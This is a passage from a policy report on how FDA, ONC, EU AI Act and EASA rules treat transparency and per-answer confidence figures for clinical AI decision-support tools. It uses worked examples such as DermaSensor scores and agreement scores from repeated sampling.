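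Under the first criterion, a model that analyzes ultrasound images or ECGs is a device, whatever it displays beside its answer. A tool that works from the radiologist's written report can still qualify as non-device software, and so can one that answers from guidelines and textbooks, as CORA does.

Under the third criterion, the FDA normally treats a single specific diagnosis or treatment as a directive, which makes the software a device. But it does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. In one FDA example, a tool that suggests diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values may show a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable".

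A supplier would be mistaken to show only "flu" whenever all 20 samples give that diagnosis. Ren and colleagues point out that samples can all give the most likely diagnosis while others are still quite possible. To establish that the alternatives are improbable, the supplier would need a calibrated probability for each disease.

### What the physician has to be able to review

The FDA recommends four kinds of information for the fourth criterion. The table applies them to an invented tool that suggests antibiotics.

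| Recommended information | Describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, intended users and intended patients | The whole tool | For hospital physicians treating adults with pneumonia |
| Inputs, how to obtain them and the data quality needed | The whole tool | Allergies, kidney function and recent antibiotics, from the current record |
| Methods, development data and validation results | The whole tool | Follows a named guideline; tested on 600 past cases from three hospitals |
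| Relevant patient details, and missing or unexpected data | This answer | No kidney test on record since March |

The description of methods should be in plain language, even if the software is proprietary. It should cover the general approach, such as a statistical model or an expert panel, and the data behind it, so that physicians can judge whether the patients in the data resemble their own. The validation results should help physicians estimate how well the software would work in their practice, including for patient groups in which its performance is untested or highly variable.

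The FDA wants the physician to see how the tool applied its logic to the individual patient. In one example that meets the criterion, a tool lists treatments for kidney failure, shows how the patient's details match the conditions in the practice guideline, and reports any expected information missing from the record. Another tool uses daily step counts to suggest follow-up for patients with chronic lung disease. It warns the physician when days are missing or the counts vary a lot.

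The examples that fail are more informative. One tool suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, and they supply a summary of its performance. The FDA would still regulate it as a device, for three reasons:

- Physicians cannot tell which details the tool takes from the patient's record or the radiologist's report.
- They do not know whether the development and validation data were independent, or how the cases were distributed by site, breast density or ethnicity.
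- They cannot see which variables had the most influence on the recommendation.

The other is a tool that ranks drugs for depression using a database of clinical studies. It makes its inputs clear but does not provide the full study reports or identify the studies that best match the patient. It also leaves out considerations such as drug label warnings.

The guidance recommends providing validation results for the whole system but does not name a measure or a minimum score. It includes no recommendation to give a confidence figure for each answer. The FDA accepts some tools whose output is a probability, such as one that estimates the risk of death within a year of a lung transplant. That figure measures the patient's risk, not how likely the software is to be right.

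### Whether an agreement score is a reviewable basis

Suppose the antibiotic tool also displays that 19 of its 20 runs chose the same drug. The guidance does not mention repeated sampling, so how it applies to this figure is open to interpretation.

FDA guidance gives some support for counting an agreement score toward what the rules require. It recommends showing what is known and unknown about the individual patient, and suggests that this may help physicians assess a recommendation's strengths and limitations. A low agreement score signals such a limitation. If the supplier also reports how often past answers with the same score were right, the score becomes a way of presenting the validation results.

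But a physician cannot review "19 of 20" in the way the fourth criterion seems to intend. The physician can check whether the record lists a penicillin allergy or whether the guideline recommends the drug, but can check the score directly only by running the model again, which would probably produce the same score and repeat any error the runs share. Adding a 95% agreement score to the mammogram tool would not fill any of its three gaps either.

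Another reason for doubt is that the criterion is meant to stop physicians from relying primarily on the software, and experiments covered earlier found that people follow wrong answers more often when the displayed confidence is high. An agreement score is therefore best treated as a supplement to the basis rather than part of it. The tool could make the score more useful by showing why one run chose a different drug from the rest. If the reason was a penicillin allergy, the physician could check whether the patient has one.

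Using a language model also makes it harder to show how the system applied its logic. When a program follows a guideline step by step, the supplier can list the conditions the patient met. Khan and Bhuyan found that a language model's citations may not reflect how it reached its answer. Physicians can still check whether the cited guideline supports the recommendation, which probably satisfies the fourth criterion if the guideline is complete and current.

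The FDA also expects recommendations to be based on inputs that include all material information. The tool that missed the warning against doxycycline in pregnancy would not meet this expectation, even though the passage it cited supported its recommendation.

### Urgent decisions and automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions. The FDA describes two kinds of resulting error: following wrong advice, and failing to act because the system gave no prompt. It expects the bias to be stronger in urgent situations, where users have too little time to consider other information. The only source it cites for this is a 2004 conference paper by Cummings on time-critical decision support.

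The FDA concludes that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision does not meet the fourth criterion, however well its supplier documents it, because the physician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. A tool that predicts a patient's long-term risk of a heart attack or similar event from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can stay outside device regulation. The same tool is a device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. An alarm for sepsis or stroke is also a device, even if it uses only the patient's record.

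The first version of the guidance, issued on 6 January, was less clear about which criterion covered urgency. National Law Review pointed out that one passage still linked urgency to the third criterion and suggested this might be an oversight. The 29 January revision removed the references, though several examples still describe urgent software as failing "Criterion 3 or 4". The FDA also considers how automated a tool is, but does not define levels of automation that suppliers could compare their products with.

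The software would still be a device if it showed a calibrated confidence figure, because reading a figure is different from reviewing its basis. The figure is attractive when an emergency physician has no time to open a guideline, since "93%" takes a second to read. The supplier would still have to give the FDA evidence that the device is safe and works, which could include tests of the figure.

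### A device with a graded output

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, which it says covers design, development, maintenance and the documents a supplier should submit for authorisation. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on AI-Enabled Medical Devices* lists performance validation, risk management plans and clear labelling of the device's functions and limitations among the recommendations, all of which describe the device as a whole. The FDA has put the final version on the "B-list" of its guidance agenda, meaning it will publish it if resources permit. Because the document is a draft, it does not require a confidence figure of any kind.

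Individual devices can still report a score for each patient. DermaSensor, which the FDA authorised in January 2024, is a handheld device that helps primary care physicians decide whether to refer a patient with a suspicious skin lesion. It shines light on the lesion, and an algorithm analyses the reflected light. The result is either "Monitor" or "Investigate Further", and "Investigate Further" comes with a score from 1 to 10.

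In the company's main trial, physicians used the device on 1,579 lesions, of which 224 were cancers. The device flagged 96% of the cancers but also 79% of the benign lesions. The table shows what each result meant.

| Result | Share of lesions that were cancer |
|---|---|
| Monitor | 3% |
| Investigate Further, all scores | 17% |
| Investigate Further, score 1 | 6% |
| Investigate Further, score 10 | 61% |

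A physician learns little from "Investigate Further" alone, because the device gave that result for about four in five lesions. The score is much more informative. A lesion that scores 10 is ten times as likely to be cancer as one that scores 1, which is itself only slightly more likely to be cancer than one marked "Monitor".

A physician who sees "10 out of 10" without the table might think the lesion is almost certainly malignant, although 39% of lesions with that score were benign. The score ranks lesions, and converting it into a probability requires the trial results. Agreement scores usually lack such a conversion.

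Those probabilities also depend on how common cancer was in the trial, where it made up 14% of the lesions. If it makes up only 5% of the lesions a clinic tests and nothing else differs, the odds formula used earlier gives a chance of cancer at a score of 10 of about 33%, down from 61%. A physician would still refer the patient, but should describe the risk differently. The FDA also required the company to run further tests after authorisation in patient groups that had few melanomas in the earlier studies.

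A supplier can tie each score to observed outcomes, as DermaSensor does, but the score is part of that product's design, so the example does not establish that every AI device has to do the same.

### Transparency rules for health record software

Many decision-support tools reach physicians through electronic health record software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies this software, and hospitals need certified products to take part in some Medicare programmes. The HTI-1 rule made transparency about predictive tools, such as sepsis alerts, a condition of certification from January 2025.

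Suppliers of certified software had to give users access to 31 facts about each tool, called source attributes. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists the main subjects, which include who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its known risks, its training data, and how well it performs. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), users had to be able to find a plain-language description on the screen, by clicking through to it or by following a link. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared these "model cards" to a nutrition label.

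HTI-1 required information about the system as a whole but no confidence figure for each answer. Like a nutrition label, a model card described the product in general, so it gave a sepsis alert's overall performance but not the chance that a particular alert was right.

ONC has now withdrawn even that requirement. Its new rule, HTI-5, removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revises seven others, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026). One of the revisions removes the model cards. Most of the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. After that, the federal certification rules will require neither a figure for each answer nor one for the whole system.

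Nonalgorithmic summarises ONC's reasons for proposing to remove the model card requirement: clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, compliance was costly enough to discourage investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. Most commenters opposed the removal, and some argued that the cards were really for the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software.

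Both sides may be right about their own readers. An overall accuracy figure did not significantly improve decisions in the income experiment, so physicians plausibly gained little from a card they had to click to see. But a purchasing committee has time to read the validation results, and it can later compare what the supplier promised with what happened.

Nonalgorithmic argues that the discrimination rule is now the only federal rule left for tools outside FDA device review. This is slightly overstated, because such tools are outside device review only if physicians can review the basis for their recommendations. A supplier that hides its methods and data risks having its product treated as a device. But the FDA does not examine these products before hospitals install them, so a hospital may be the first to notice that the information is missing.

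Hospitals can still ask for the 31 attributes in their purchase contracts, and ask again at every model update, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. For a tool that displays agreement scores, a hospital would need to add several items that were never on the list:

- the number of samples and the prompt used to compute the score
- the share of right answers at each score level, with the number of cases
- the same results for important groups of patients
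- a promise to recalibrate when the model changes

Hospitals will also have to monitor the tools themselves. Nonalgorithmic recommends recording which alerts clinicians override and which outputs they reverse. It shows why such records are useful with the example of a Medicare pilot that uses AI to review requests for treatment. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. Clinicians therefore approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not, which could only be known from a record of both decisions. A hospital that also stored the confidence scores could check whether the reversals were concentrated among the low scores.

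### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets detailed transparency requirements for "high-risk" systems. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if an independent body must assess the device before sale. The Act also lists high-risk uses, including the triage of emergency patients.

The rules treat legal tools less uniformly. The list of high-risk uses includes AI that helps courts research and interpret facts and law, but not AI that helps lawyers do the same for their clients, so the same research product could be high-risk when a court uses it and not when a law firm does. Lawyers' main protection is their professional duty to verify the tool's output, which applies whatever the tool displays.

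Article 13 covers what suppliers must tell the organisations that use their systems. Systems must be designed to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its expected accuracy, the metrics used to measure that accuracy, and any foreseeable circumstances that could reduce it. Where appropriate, they must also give the system's performance for specific groups of people and describe the data used to train and test it.

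Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to have an appropriate level of accuracy throughout its life. The supplier must declare that level and the relevant accuracy metrics in the instructions. The article does not define "appropriate" as a number, prescribe a metric or mention calibration.

The supplier of the invented hospital's system might declare an accuracy of 71% without showing how accuracy varied with the agreement score. Article 13 requires instructions that make the output interpretable, so the hospital could reasonably argue that it needs the accuracy at each score level to interpret the score. But that argument applies only if the system displays an agreement score, which Article 13 does not require.

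Separate results for children are easier to demand. Article 13 calls for results on specific groups where appropriate, and a supplier would struggle to justify not reporting the large gap between adults and children.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires a supplier to design and deliver the system so that the people who oversee it can understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act describes much as the FDA does. The FDA uses the idea of automation bias to decide which software it will regulate, whereas the EU uses it as a design requirement for systems that are already regulated.

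A calibrated probability could help a supplier meet Article 14 because it helps physicians judge when to doubt the system, but an uncalibrated one could mislead them. The article does not specify how a supplier should show that its display works. Asking physicians whether they understand the score would provide weak evidence, since people can prefer a display that does not improve their decisions. Testing whether they reject more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones would provide much better evidence.

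Taken together, the three articles require accuracy information for the whole system, but no confidence figure for each answer.

The requirements also take effect later than the Act's other provisions. The 2024 text set start dates of 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and 2 August 2027 for products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these to, at the latest, 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products, mainly because the technical standards that suppliers need were not ready. If those dates applied, a hospital buying an AI medical device could not rely on these three articles until August 2028 and would have to obtain the same information by contract, as US hospitals now do.

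### A reliability indication in aviation

Aviation guidance comes closer to asking for a confidence figure with each answer. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers to build systems that can indicate how reliable an output is, as part of the explanation given to the user. The indication should be based on actual measurements or an estimate of uncertainty. EASA also expects the system to monitor whether it is operating in the conditions it was designed for, and expects training to cover how users should respond to the resulting warnings. The paper is guidance, not law, and does not prescribe a percentage, so a simple warning could be enough if it has a measured basis. A hospital equivalent would be a display that warns the radiologist when the patient is a child and the supplier validated the system only on adults, even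 if all 20 sampled answers agree.
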